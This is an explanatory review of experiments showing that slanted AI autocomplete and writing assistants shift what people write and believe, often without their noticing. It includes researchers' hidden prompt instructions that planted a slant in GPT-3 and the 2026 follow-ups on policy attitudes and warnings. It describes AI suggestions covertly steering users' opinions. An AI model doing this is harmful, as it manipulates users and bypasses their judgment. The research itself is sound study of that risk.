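# Unintended opinion shifts from everyday use of AI writing assistants

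## AI writing assistants and the measurement of opinion

An AI writing assistant is software that completes, drafts or revises a person's writing using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict likely next words. Google and Microsoft build such assistants into email, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT do similar work on request. In several experiments, people who wrote with an assistant took a different position from people who wrote alone, and in some of them the writers also reported different views afterwards. An unintended opinion shift is a change of this kind that nobody wanted.

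### Three ways of writing with AI

An inline suggestion, or autocomplete, is proposed text that appears at the cursor while a person types. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues built an assistant that makes such suggestions, similar to Smart Compose in Gmail or predictive text in Outlook. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the editor sent the text so far to a language model, and a continuation began to appear about a second and a half after the pause. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or ignore it and keep typing.

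When drafting with an AI assistant, a person gives a short instruction, perhaps with a few notes, and gets back a whole email or post. The amount of input varies a good deal. In experiments on political writing, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, sometimes gave the model only a number from 0 to 100 for the writer's agreement with a proposition, and sometimes the writer's reasons as bullet points. When the model has only a number, it has to supply every argument, and the writer just approves or changes them.

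Revising starts from a text that the person has already written. The request can be as narrow as fixing the grammar or as broad as "improve this". *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of students working with a chatbot, distinguishes draft requests, in which the chatbot produces preliminary content, from revision requests, in which it transforms content that the student developed. Of these uses, revising seems the least likely to shift a person's opinion, because the writer has committed to a position before using the software. Later sections examine whether this holds in practice.

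Real sessions mix these uses. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) watched people write an essay when they could use a chatbot. Some asked for ideas, some wrote a first paragraph and had the chatbot finish the rest, some wanted comments on a finished essay, and some asked for the whole essay. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), an experiment on story writing, 38% of requests to the AI were for editing, 30% for drafting, and only 3% for spelling or grammar checks.

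### How many people write with AI

The available figures cover chatbot users and messages, so the number of people who write with AI has to be inferred. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large sample of conversations by topic and found that writing was among the three most common topics overall and the most common at work. Writing made up 28.1% of all messages and 39.6% of work messages in OpenAI's global figures, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) uses as a comparison.

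By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If 28% of those concerned writing, that makes about 700 million writing requests a day, or 21 billion a month. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the figures may come from different dates, but it fits the "tens of billions" of monthly requests that Röttger and colleagues mention.

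Much of this is revision. In roughly two thirds of work messages about writing, users ask the chatbot to edit, critique or summarise existing text, according to the Chatterji data reported in HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. Editing is also common in Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified about 175,000 prompts to Copilot's chat version from one week of February 2026 and found that almost a quarter were requests to edit a text.

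These numbers overstate how often people use AI to write about their opinions, because "writing" includes translation and fiction, which together made up more than half of the writing conversations in the Australian sample that Ma and colleagues studied. The share of conversations in which someone states a view on a contested question must be much smaller, and none of these sources measures it. The numbers also understate the use of writing assistants because they leave out inline suggestions. The ChatGPT data cover only messages to a chatbot, and Counts and colleagues excluded the help that users get directly inside a document or mailbox. The best-known experiment tested inline suggestions, the kind of assistance with the poorest usage data.

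Chatbot use is also uneven. In February 2026, 51% of US adults did not use chatbots and 24% used them daily (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). Among employed adults, 38% had used them for tasks at work (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

### Three things that can shift

The claim that an AI writing assistant changed someone's opinion can mean at least three things, and researchers measure each differently. The expressed opinion is the position a text conveys, as judged by readers or by a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories). The attributed opinion is the position readers believe the writer holds. The attitude is the position the writer reports in a survey.

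Hanna, an invented writer, wants to post on her town's forum about a plan to close the market square to cars. She would put herself at 60 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), because she likes the idea but worries about deliveries to the shops. If she wrote without an AI assistant, a careful coder would rate her post at 60, and readers would guess that she stands at about 60.

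Suppose autocomplete finishes two of her sentences, both times with a point in favour of the plan, and she accepts the suggestions because they read well. A coder who sees only the text now rates it 75. Her neighbours, who have heard her complain about deliveries for months, still think she is a lukewarm supporter. The next day she answers 60 on a survey, so only the opinion expressed in her text has changed.

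On another day she writes the post herself and asks a chatbot to polish it. The chatbot keeps every claim, including the worry about deliveries, and the coder still scores the post at 60. But the new version is fluent and self-assured, and strangers who read it guess that the author is a firm supporter, at around 75. The attributed opinion has moved, although the post makes the same case and her own opinion hasn't changed.

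In another case, she sees the suggestions and rejects them all. One included the point that children could walk to school across the square, which had not occurred to her. She posts exactly what she had planned, but a week later she answers 68 on the survey, so her attitude has changed even though her post doesn't show it.

The distinction between expressed and attributed opinion is the hardest to maintain in practice, because researchers measure both by having people read a text. Only the questions differ. To measure expressed opinion, Jakesch and colleagues had judges label each sentence according to whether it argued that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. To measure attributed opinion, Röttger and colleagues asked readers, who did not know that AI was involved, about the writer's political opinion, confidence, education and income. Neither measurement can replace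 a survey of the writers, because assisted posts can lean one way even if the writers have not changed their minds. Surveys, however, record only what people are willing to report on the day.

### How an experiment isolates a shift

Experimenters randomly assign people to conditions because comparing existing users of AI assistants with non-users would reveal little about the assistants' effects. Those two groups differ in age, occupation and probably politics, any of which could explain a difference in what they write. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything, including their initial opinions. Any later difference must then come from the treatment or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

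Jakesch and colleagues divided 1,506 people into three groups of roughly equal size. The control group wrote a post without an assistant, the second group had an assistant whose suggestions praised social media, and the third had one whose suggestions criticised it. If merely having an assistant made people write more cheerfully, both assisted groups would shift in the same direction, so if they move apart, the content of the suggestions is the more likely cause.

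Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of their 100 participants access to a chatbot, but those 55 chose how much to use it, and the researchers classed 28 of them as light users. Because access was assigned at random, comparing everyone who had it with everyone who didn't is a sound test of its effect. Singling out the heavy users gives weaker evidence, because people who hand an essay over to a chatbot may have cared less about the question to begin with.

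Asking for people's views both before and after the writing task lets researchers compute each person's change, which is more precise. But people who have just declared a position may feel bound to stick to it, and may also guess what the study is about. To avoid the first problem, Jakesch and colleagues asked about attitudes only after the task and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. This left them without a direct record of each participant's starting view. They asked participants at the end to recall their earlier view, but the recalled answers had also shifted slightly with the treatment.

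Another design compares text each writer produced alone with text they produced with AI. Röttger and colleagues had every participant write an opinion paragraph alone and then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion, so that readers could judge both. Differences between writers therefore don't affect the comparison, which makes the design well suited to questions about the text. It is less suited to testing whether an assistant changes what people think, since all the writers had worked out their reasons before they saw any AI text.

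### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average):

d = (average of assisted group − average of control group) / standard deviation

If a control group averages 50 on Hanna's 100-point scale and an assisted group averages 55, with a standard deviation of 20, then d = 5/20 = 0.25. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average assisted writer scores higher than about 60% of the control group, instead of 50%. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the opinions in the posts differed from the control group's by 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so d = 0.5 and the corresponding figure is about 69%. They call this a large effect, although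 it is medium by the rule of thumb that the psychologist Jacob Cohen popularised (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large).

Cohen's d depends on how much people's answers vary, as well as on the size of the shift. A five-point shift gives d = 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20 points, but d = 0.5 if it is 10. Cohen's d also describes only the average change. An average shift of five points could mean that everyone moved by five, or that a quarter of the people moved by twenty and the rest not at all, which are rather different situations for a democracy.

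### Unintended shifts and planted ones

Here, a shift is unintended when neither the user nor the developer sought it. Hanna wanted a tidy sentence, and the company wanted a suggestion she would accept. The shift would have been intended if she had asked the chatbot to make her post more forceful, or if the company had tuned its assistant to promote a policy. The definition doesn't settle who is responsible. A developer may know that the model favors certain opinions and release it anyway, and the shift would still be unintended if nobody wanted it.

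Jakesch and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for the influence of a model that produces some views more often than others, and note that a model can be "opinionated by accident". One suspected source of such opinions is preference training, in which developers train a model to produce the outputs raters like best.

Much of the evidence comes from opinionated assistants, which experimenters have instructed to favour one side, rather than default assistants, which people use as their makers ship them. Researchers plant a lean mainly because larger effects are easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. An effect of d = 0.2 takes about 400 per group, and Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 500. If a default assistant leaned a quarter as strongly and the effect shrank in proportion,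 d would be 0.05 and each group would need about 6,400. A planted lean also has a known direction, whereas a default assistant may lean one way on taxes, the other way on immigration, and not at all on social media. Jakesch and colleagues also wanted to find out whether someone could use such tools to shift people's views deliberately.

An experiment of this kind can show that suggestions with a consistent slant can change what people write, and perhaps what they then report thinking. It cannot show whether the assistant on an ordinary phone has a slant, or in which direction. Estimating the effect of a weaker slant from the result is also guesswork, since a weak slant might have a disproportionately small effect, or might go unnoticed by writers who would have spotted a strong one. Jakesch and colleagues concede that deployed models will mostly be less one-sided than theirs. They also argue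 that their design could understate the influence of even a weak slant, because their participants used the assistant once, while real users return to it regularly and millions of them share the same model. The argument is reasonable, but a single session cannot test it. The effects of repeated exposure might add up, or people might get used to the suggestions and stop reading them.

Experiments with default assistants address a more practical question: how current products affect people's writing. Röttger and colleagues tested versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT at their default settings and, in their main study, did not instruct them to favor a side. Results from such experiments are harder to explain because a default assistant changes tone, length, vocabulary and argument all at once. They also become outdated faster. The three models were current in June 2025, and findings about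 how they write may not hold for their successors. Findings about how people respond to slanted suggestions depend less on which model produced the suggestions.

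## The 2023 experiment on essays about social media

Researchers studied predictive text in restaurant and film reviews before anyone tested it on a public issue. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) noted that online reviews are mostly favourable, averaging 3.6 stars out of 5 in their Yelp restaurant data. To correct for this, they trained a phrase predictor on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating, but its suggestions were still biased towards the positive. At the start of sentences, crowd workers judged the suggestion more positive than the reviewer's original words in 164 of 263 cases. The bias was unintended, and the researchers weren't sure what caused it. One possibility they mention is that even negative reviews often begin with something nice.

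They then asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their phones. The keyboard offered phrases skewed toward praise for two of the reviews and toward criticism for the other two. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones, a gap about three quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star. The amount of negative content did not differ detectably, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard offered more praise than criticism.

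Participants also rated each restaurant before and after writing. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive phrases and by 0.10 with the negative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The phrases had changed the opinions participants expressed in writing, but with only 38 people, the study could not rule out a modest change in their attitudes as well.

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), by the same three researchers, found that people wrote shorter and more predictable image captions when they were shown text suggestions. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), Bhat, Agashe and colleagues had 14 amateur writers in India think aloud while writing film reviews with an assistant that gave slanted suggestions. The writers often took parts of a suggestion even when they disagreed with it as a whole.

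### How the assistant got its opinion

Jakesch and colleagues studied a public issue rather than reviews, with a sample large enough to detect a fairly small change in attitude. On a page that looked like a Reddit discussion, they asked "Is social media good for society?", a question taken from ProCon.org, a website about controversial issues. Participants had to reply in at least five sentences. They were US adults recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average. Six in ten leaned liberal and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample was not representative of the country.

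The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful available language model. To make it take a side, the researchers added hidden instructions to the participant's text. They began with a prefix, an instruction placed before the text to explain why social media is good for society (or bad, for the other group). In early trials this worked until a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, when the model began to support the writer's view instead. The researchers therefore added an infix, an instruction to write one more sentence on the assigned side, just before the writer's latest sentence.

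GPT-3 tended to go along with writers who had taken a clear position, even when the prefix told it to argue the opposite. The infix weakened this tendency, which matters for interpreting the results. If ordinary autocomplete also goes along with such writers, its own lean will influence them less than it influences people who haven't yet taken a position.

To check the result, the researchers had judges label a sample of the suggestions. 86% of the suggestions supported the assigned side when the model supplied a whole sentence, but only 62% did when it finished a sentence that the participant had begun. The same pool of 500 judges labelled the 9,223 sentences in participants' posts, and they agreed 84% of the time when more than one judge labelled a sentence.

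### What participants wrote

Each assistant moved the posts toward its own side. The first two columns of numbers describe the sentences in the posts, and the last two describe answers to the later survey question on whether social media is good for society.

| Group | Sentences arguing "good" | Sentences arguing "bad" | Survey answer "yes" | Survey answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant praising social media | 45% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
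| No assistant | 28% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Assistant criticising social media | 18% | 53% | 26% | 41% |

The share of favourable sentences rose from 28% in the control group to 45% among participants with the favourable assistant, an increase by a factor of 1.6. The odds of a favourable sentence roughly doubled, from 28:72 to 45:55. Jakesch and colleagues report that participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and that those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. Both figures come from a logistic regression, which compares odds. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), Cornell University's account of the study, also uses the phrase "twice as likely".

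On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's suggestions, wrote about 25% jointly with it, and took 11.5% entirely from it. About one in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten had the assistant write more than three quarters of their post.

Even this apparently light use could account for most of the shift in the posts. If the accepted text leaned as strongly as the suggestions the judges labelled, and if it replaced sentences like the control group's, it would move the average post by roughly 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, out of an observed 0.29. The true contribution may be smaller, because people accepted more text when they already agreed with it. They wrote 59% of their sentences alone when the suggestions matched their likely view, and 72% when the suggestions opposed it. Still, expressed opinion could shift a lot even if the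 assistant didn't change the sentences people wrote themselves.

Participants may have accepted text simply to finish quickly. Those who took less than 160 seconds shifted by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes (d = 0.34). Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't explain all of it. Writing times weren't randomly assigned, though, and accepting suggestions itself saves time, which weakens the comparison. People may have finished early because they accepted a lot of text, whatever their reason for accepting it. Still, four minutes is ample time to write five sentences, so haste alone is a poor explanation for the shift among people who took that long.

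### What they reported afterwards

Participants answered the survey without suggestions, so the convenience of accepting them cannot directly explain the answers. In the control group, 35% answered that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction (d = 0.19).

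These shifts are less than half the size of the shift in the posts. On a scale where "no", "neutral" and "yes" are one step apart, the favourable assistant raised the average answer by 0.18 of a step, equivalent to 18 in every 100 people moving one step towards "yes". It seems plausible that attitudes moved less than text, because a writer can leave a sentence in without being convinced by it.

Participants took the survey minutes after writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in opinion was probably short-lived, but they did not measure it again later. They invited participants to a later debriefing, which explained the experiment and linked to a nonpartisan list of arguments on both sides.

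Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose likely view matched it, 10% disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose likely view was the opposite, 30% disagreed and 52% agreed. About a fifth of the participants with the opposite view thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a third of those with the matching view.

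These answers probably overstate how well the slant was hidden. The question asked whether the suggestions were both sensible and balanced, and someone who found them sensible but one-sided might well have agreed. The split between shared and opposed views is also imprecise because it relies on participants' memory of their earlier opinions. Someone who was persuaded by the assistant and misremembered their earlier opinion would be counted as having agreed with it from the start.

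### Latent persuasion and how it might work

Jakesch and colleagues contrast latent persuasion with ordinary persuasion, where someone designs a message for an audience. They compare it to a nudge, a design that makes one choice easier than another, such as a form with a box already ticked. An assistant can similarly make some views easier to express than others. Unlike a visibly ticked box, a model's tendency to produce certain opinions may be hidden even from its developers, and it may differ between users and products.

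The researchers also describe a possible feedback loop. Other people read the assisted posts, and if those posts later become training data, the next model could lean further in the same direction. The experiment didn't test either step.

Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways in which the assistant could have changed attitudes. The first is informational influence, meaning that participants may have read an argument they hadn't thought of and found it convincing. The researchers doubt that this is the full explanation, partly because the posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This objection isn't very strong, because the posts contain text accepted from the assistant, which would lean that way from the start whether or not the writer had changed their mind. Nobody measured attitudes during the writing,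 so they could still have changed gradually. The researchers also point to participants' low awareness of the slant, but people can learn from a one-sided source without noticing that it is one-sided.

Normative influence is one possible explanation. People adjust their views to meet others' expectations, and they may treat software as a social partner whose approval matters. Participants' high opinion of the assistant supports this explanation. Of those whose view it shared, 84% called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those whose view it opposed disagreed that it was knowledgeable. But the experiment presented the assistant as a tool, without a name or personality, and nothing in participants' comments suggested that they felt obliged to go along with it.

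Jakesch and colleagues lean toward behavioural influence as the explanation. A suggestion interrupts the writer, who has to read and evaluate it and may then accept it. A person without firm views who has written a favourable sentence about social media may conclude that they view it fairly favourably, as the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts. As support, the researchers note that the assistant strongly influenced participants who accepted many suggestions. But participants chose how much to accept, so those who accepted many suggestions may have been easier to persuade or already closer to the assistant's view.

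The design cannot separate the three explanations. It would have helped to include a group that read the same arguments as plain text and then wrote unaided. If their attitudes had shifted just as far, the likely cause would be the arguments themselves rather than their delivery through autocomplete.

### Pleasing the researchers

Participants in an experiment may guess what the researchers hope to find and help them find it. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and the concern goes back to work by Martin Orne in 1962. Arnold and colleagues considered it the most serious threat to applying their restaurant findings outside the study. They called their suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't take them as instructions about what to write.

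Jakesch and colleagues placed other material between the writing task and the main survey question, and later asked participants what they thought the study was about. About 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions. Even if all of them gave the answer their assistant favoured, which is unlikely, and would otherwise have answered like the control group, they would account for only about three quarters of the shift in the survey. Others may have vaguely suspected the study's purpose without writing it down, so the check makes it less likely that such suspicions explain the whole shift but doesn't rule it out.

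Broader research on demand effects also suggests that their influence is limited. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science designs with more than 12,000 online respondents and told a random subset what the researchers expected. This did not change the results on average, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* used Prolific, the same platform as Jakesch and colleagues, and found that learning the hypothesis did not change participants' judgments or attitudes. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

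Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) deliberately pushed participants in opposite directions to test whether an ill-intentioned researcher could manufacture a finding. The pressure never removed or reversed a real effect, but in larger online samples it could create a small difference where none existed. Jakesch and colleagues applied no such pressure, but they also had a large online sample and found a small effect on attitudes. Experimenter demand may have added a little to the survey result, though it probably did not produce all of it.

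### Starting opinions, the topic and the model

Nobody surveyed participants before the task, but the groups probably started out with similar opinions. With about 500 people per group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.12 standard deviations between two groups, and both survey effects are larger than that. The missing baseline is a bigger problem for the analyses that divide participants by their earlier opinion, because they rely on recalled opinions, which shifted by 0.14 standard deviations with the treatment.

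It isn't clear that asking beforehand would have caused the problems Jakesch and colleagues feared. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that asking the same question before and after a treatment did little to distort results, and they recommended the practice. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that this conclusion rests on six experiments with fairly experienced survey takers. A follow-up to the 2023 experiment, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, included a baseline survey.

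The choice of topic probably made a shift in opinion easier to find. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media because people had mixed views on it and did not hold them firmly, and they say the result may not apply to issues on which people have firm views. Waldron reports that the team repeated the experiment with a different topic and again found that participants were swayed, but gives neither the topic nor the size of the effect, so this adds only a little evidence.

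The planted lean was strong, so the experiment supports only limited conclusions about ordinary products. It also used GPT-3, which is long out of date. Newer models write better and follow instructions more reliably, which might make a planted lean more effective. But people now have more experience with AI text and may be warier of it.

A study of a different task gives some evidence that a current assistant can strongly influence people's choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. At each of several decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15%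 mentioned the agent in any answer. But the specialists had asked for help with technical choices that had no clear right answer, so they may have had less reason to resist than people writing about a political question on which they already have a view.

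## The 2026 experiments on autocomplete and policy attitudes

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the follow-up to the 2023 experiment, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In it, Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, report two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The team again used opinionated assistants, but changed the topic from social media to public policy, recorded people's starting views, and added a comparison with plain text.

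### Suggestions compared with a list of arguments

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another used an autocomplete assistant, running on OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5, that suggested passages of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group wrote without autocomplete after reading a list of pro-testing arguments that the researchers had generated with AI. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated topics to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

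Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group's, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). That shift is a little under an eighth of the scale's range. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation of between 1 and 1.4 points, which would put the effect size d somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the survey answers in 2023.

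The list supplies the plain-text comparison that the 2023 experiment lacked. This comparison is needed because people can change their minds just from reading AI text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw AI-generated summaries in search results on four debated topics, without writing anything, reported attitudes closer to the summaries' position than people who saw none.

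Let A be the average attitude in the group with the assistant, L the average in the group with the list, and C the average in the control group. Then

A − C = (L − C) + (A − L)

The left side is the total effect, nearly half a point. L − C is the effect of reading the arguments as a list, and A − L is what autocomplete adds. If the arguments alone explained the shift, A − L would be close to zero. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, which carries Cornell's press release and the published abstract, the attitudes of people who read the list "did not shift as much". This rules out the simplest explanation, that the assistant only supplies information.

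The difference A − L could reflect closer attention or better-fitting arguments, as well as any effect of composing a text around them. People read the list once, before they started writing, and could skim it. The suggestions appeared one at a time, where the writer was looking, and continued the sentence the writer had begun. Prominence alone can matter, as in the search experiment, where summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle.

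The researchers' explanations of the influence vary between versions. One preprint abstract attributed part of it to writers including the biased viewpoints in their own text. Another preprint version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, claimed only that the added information did not fully explain the influence. The published abstract is similarly cautious, which seems right because the design shows that something besides the arguments mattered but doesn't identify what it was.

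Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to pinpoint a mechanism, and named several candidates. All of them predict roughly the same survey answers. One is self-perception, which the team had favoured in 2023. Another is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written something one doesn't believe, which people can relieve by adjusting their stated opinion. A third is biased scanning, in which writing for one side makes that side's arguments come to mind more easily during the survey.

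### Policy questions and a baseline survey

In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms (GMOs) or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The assistant now ran on GPT-4. Its suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and GMOs, and conservative on felon voting and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant typed "In my view,", the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Because a suggestion like this includes a reason for its position, it can also persuade people through its argument.

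The assistant's suggestions were slanted in different political directions, as with the two opposed assistants in 2023. This makes it less likely that a general effect of AI, such as making people more liberal, would be mistaken for an effect of the slant. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position across the topics. Mor Naaman, the senior author, also reports that the effect held for participants of different political leanings.

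The researchers surveyed participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. A treatment can distort answers given after it, while questions asked just before it can change how people react, a dilemma that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Leaving several weeks between the survey and the task keeps the baseline free of the treatment and gives people time to forget the question. Opinions can also drift in that time, for instance because of the news, but drift would affect the control group too. The control group's attitudes did not shift, while those of people with the assistant moved from their baseline towards the position its suggestions supported.

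The 2026 experiments answer the main doubts about the 2023 survey result. The evidence for a shift no longer depends on assuming that the groups started out alike, and the shift appears on issues where many people already have an opinion. However, the slants were still deliberately built into the AI's suggestions. Naaman says that when the team first wrote about the subject, people asked why an AI would be purposefully biased, and that deliberate bias has since become "a very plausible scenario".

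Participants again noticed little bias or influence. Roughly three quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The question about the suggestions is as imprecise a measure as it was in 2023, because it asks about reasonableness and balance together.

### The people who accepted nothing

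About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted as well. If that is right, seeing the suggestions is enough to influence users, even if they reject every one. News reports gave this finding prominence, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall shift.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which leaves it unclear whether those participants' own attitudes shifted. An average over everyone who had the assistant should include them, because random assignment put them in that group, but it can be well above zero even if none of their attitudes changed. If 70% of the group shifted by 0.65 points and the other 30% not at all, the average would still be about 0.45.

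Even a separate average for the people who accepted no suggestions would be difficult to interpret. Random assignment made the whole assistant group comparable with the whole control group, but it did not make these refusers comparable with any other group, because they selected themselves by how they responded to the suggestions. The control group presumably includes people who would also have refused every suggestion, but they cannot be identified because they were never shown any.

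Suppose half of all participants are sceptics who rate standardized testing at 2 and half are supporters who rate it at 4, so the control group averages 3. Suppose also that the assistant, which favours testing, changes nobody's mind. If 20% of the sceptics and 40% of the supporters accept none of its suggestions, these refusers make up 30% of the assistant group and average 3.33. They seem to have moved a third of a point towards the assistant's position. If the percentages are reversed, they average 2.67 and seem to have moved away from it.

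Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the bias can be any size and go in either direction. In their example, a civics class is meant to raise voter turnout. Students who are still uninterested in politics after the class are harder to reach than uninterested students who never took it, so comparing the two groups could make a useful class look harmful. Even specialists often make this mistake. Of 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 selected on or adjusted for something the treatment could have affected.

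This bias may well make the effect look smaller than it was. In 2023, people wrote more of their sentences alone when the suggestions opposed their view. If refusers in the new experiment also tended to disagree with the suggestions from the start, comparing them with the full control group would understate how far they moved. But people with strong opinions and plenty to say might also ignore suggestions they agree with. The baseline in the second experiment lets researchers compare refusers with their own earlier answers, though refusers may still be more or less easily swayed than other people.

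A better test would disable the tab key for a random half of the writers, so that they could see the suggestions but not accept them. Search summaries also shift attitudes, so the shift would probably persist among these writers, though its size is harder to guess.

### Warnings before and after writing

The researchers expected warnings to help, since similar measures had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others immediately after it. Neither measure reduced the shift.

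Descriptions of the warning differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias, which fits Naaman's account. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about possible misinformation, and Science News compares it to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. These warnings would prepare a reader for different things. Someone warned about mistakes will check facts, but an argument that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment isn't a factual mistake in the usual sense.

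"Nothing helped" may also be too strong. If the researchers split 1,097 people evenly into control, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups, each group had about 275. By the rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group, the experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations between warned and unwarned writers. If the unwarned writers shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, a warning would have had to remove 60% of that shift for the experiment to detect its effect reliably. The baseline survey makes the comparison more precise, but the experiment could still have missed a warning that removed a quarter of the shift. Williams-Ceci's more careful wording, that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, fits these numbers better.

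### Why warnings seemed to work elsewhere

The titles of two 2026 papers suggest that warnings do work. In one of them, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to change their minds, discussed the issue with them for three rounds. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.93 among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. It fell by 0.86 in another group, who also read about the political donations or statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw him pictured with a politician from that party.

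The strongest warning therefore removed 28% of the persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The experiment also tested a milder message, which explained that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them and called them helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth. This message had no detectable effect. The preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, reports an estimate of 0.017 standard deviations (standard error 0.058), so the message is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about a sixth. If the warning in the autocomplete experiment resembled this message, the two results agree.

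The partisan warnings seem to have worked because they gave people a reason to argue. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more in the chat and pushed back more. Arguing with a chatbot is easy because it presents its case openly and users can reply. An inline suggestion is half a sentence in the writer's own voice, and the obvious response is to accept it or keep typing.

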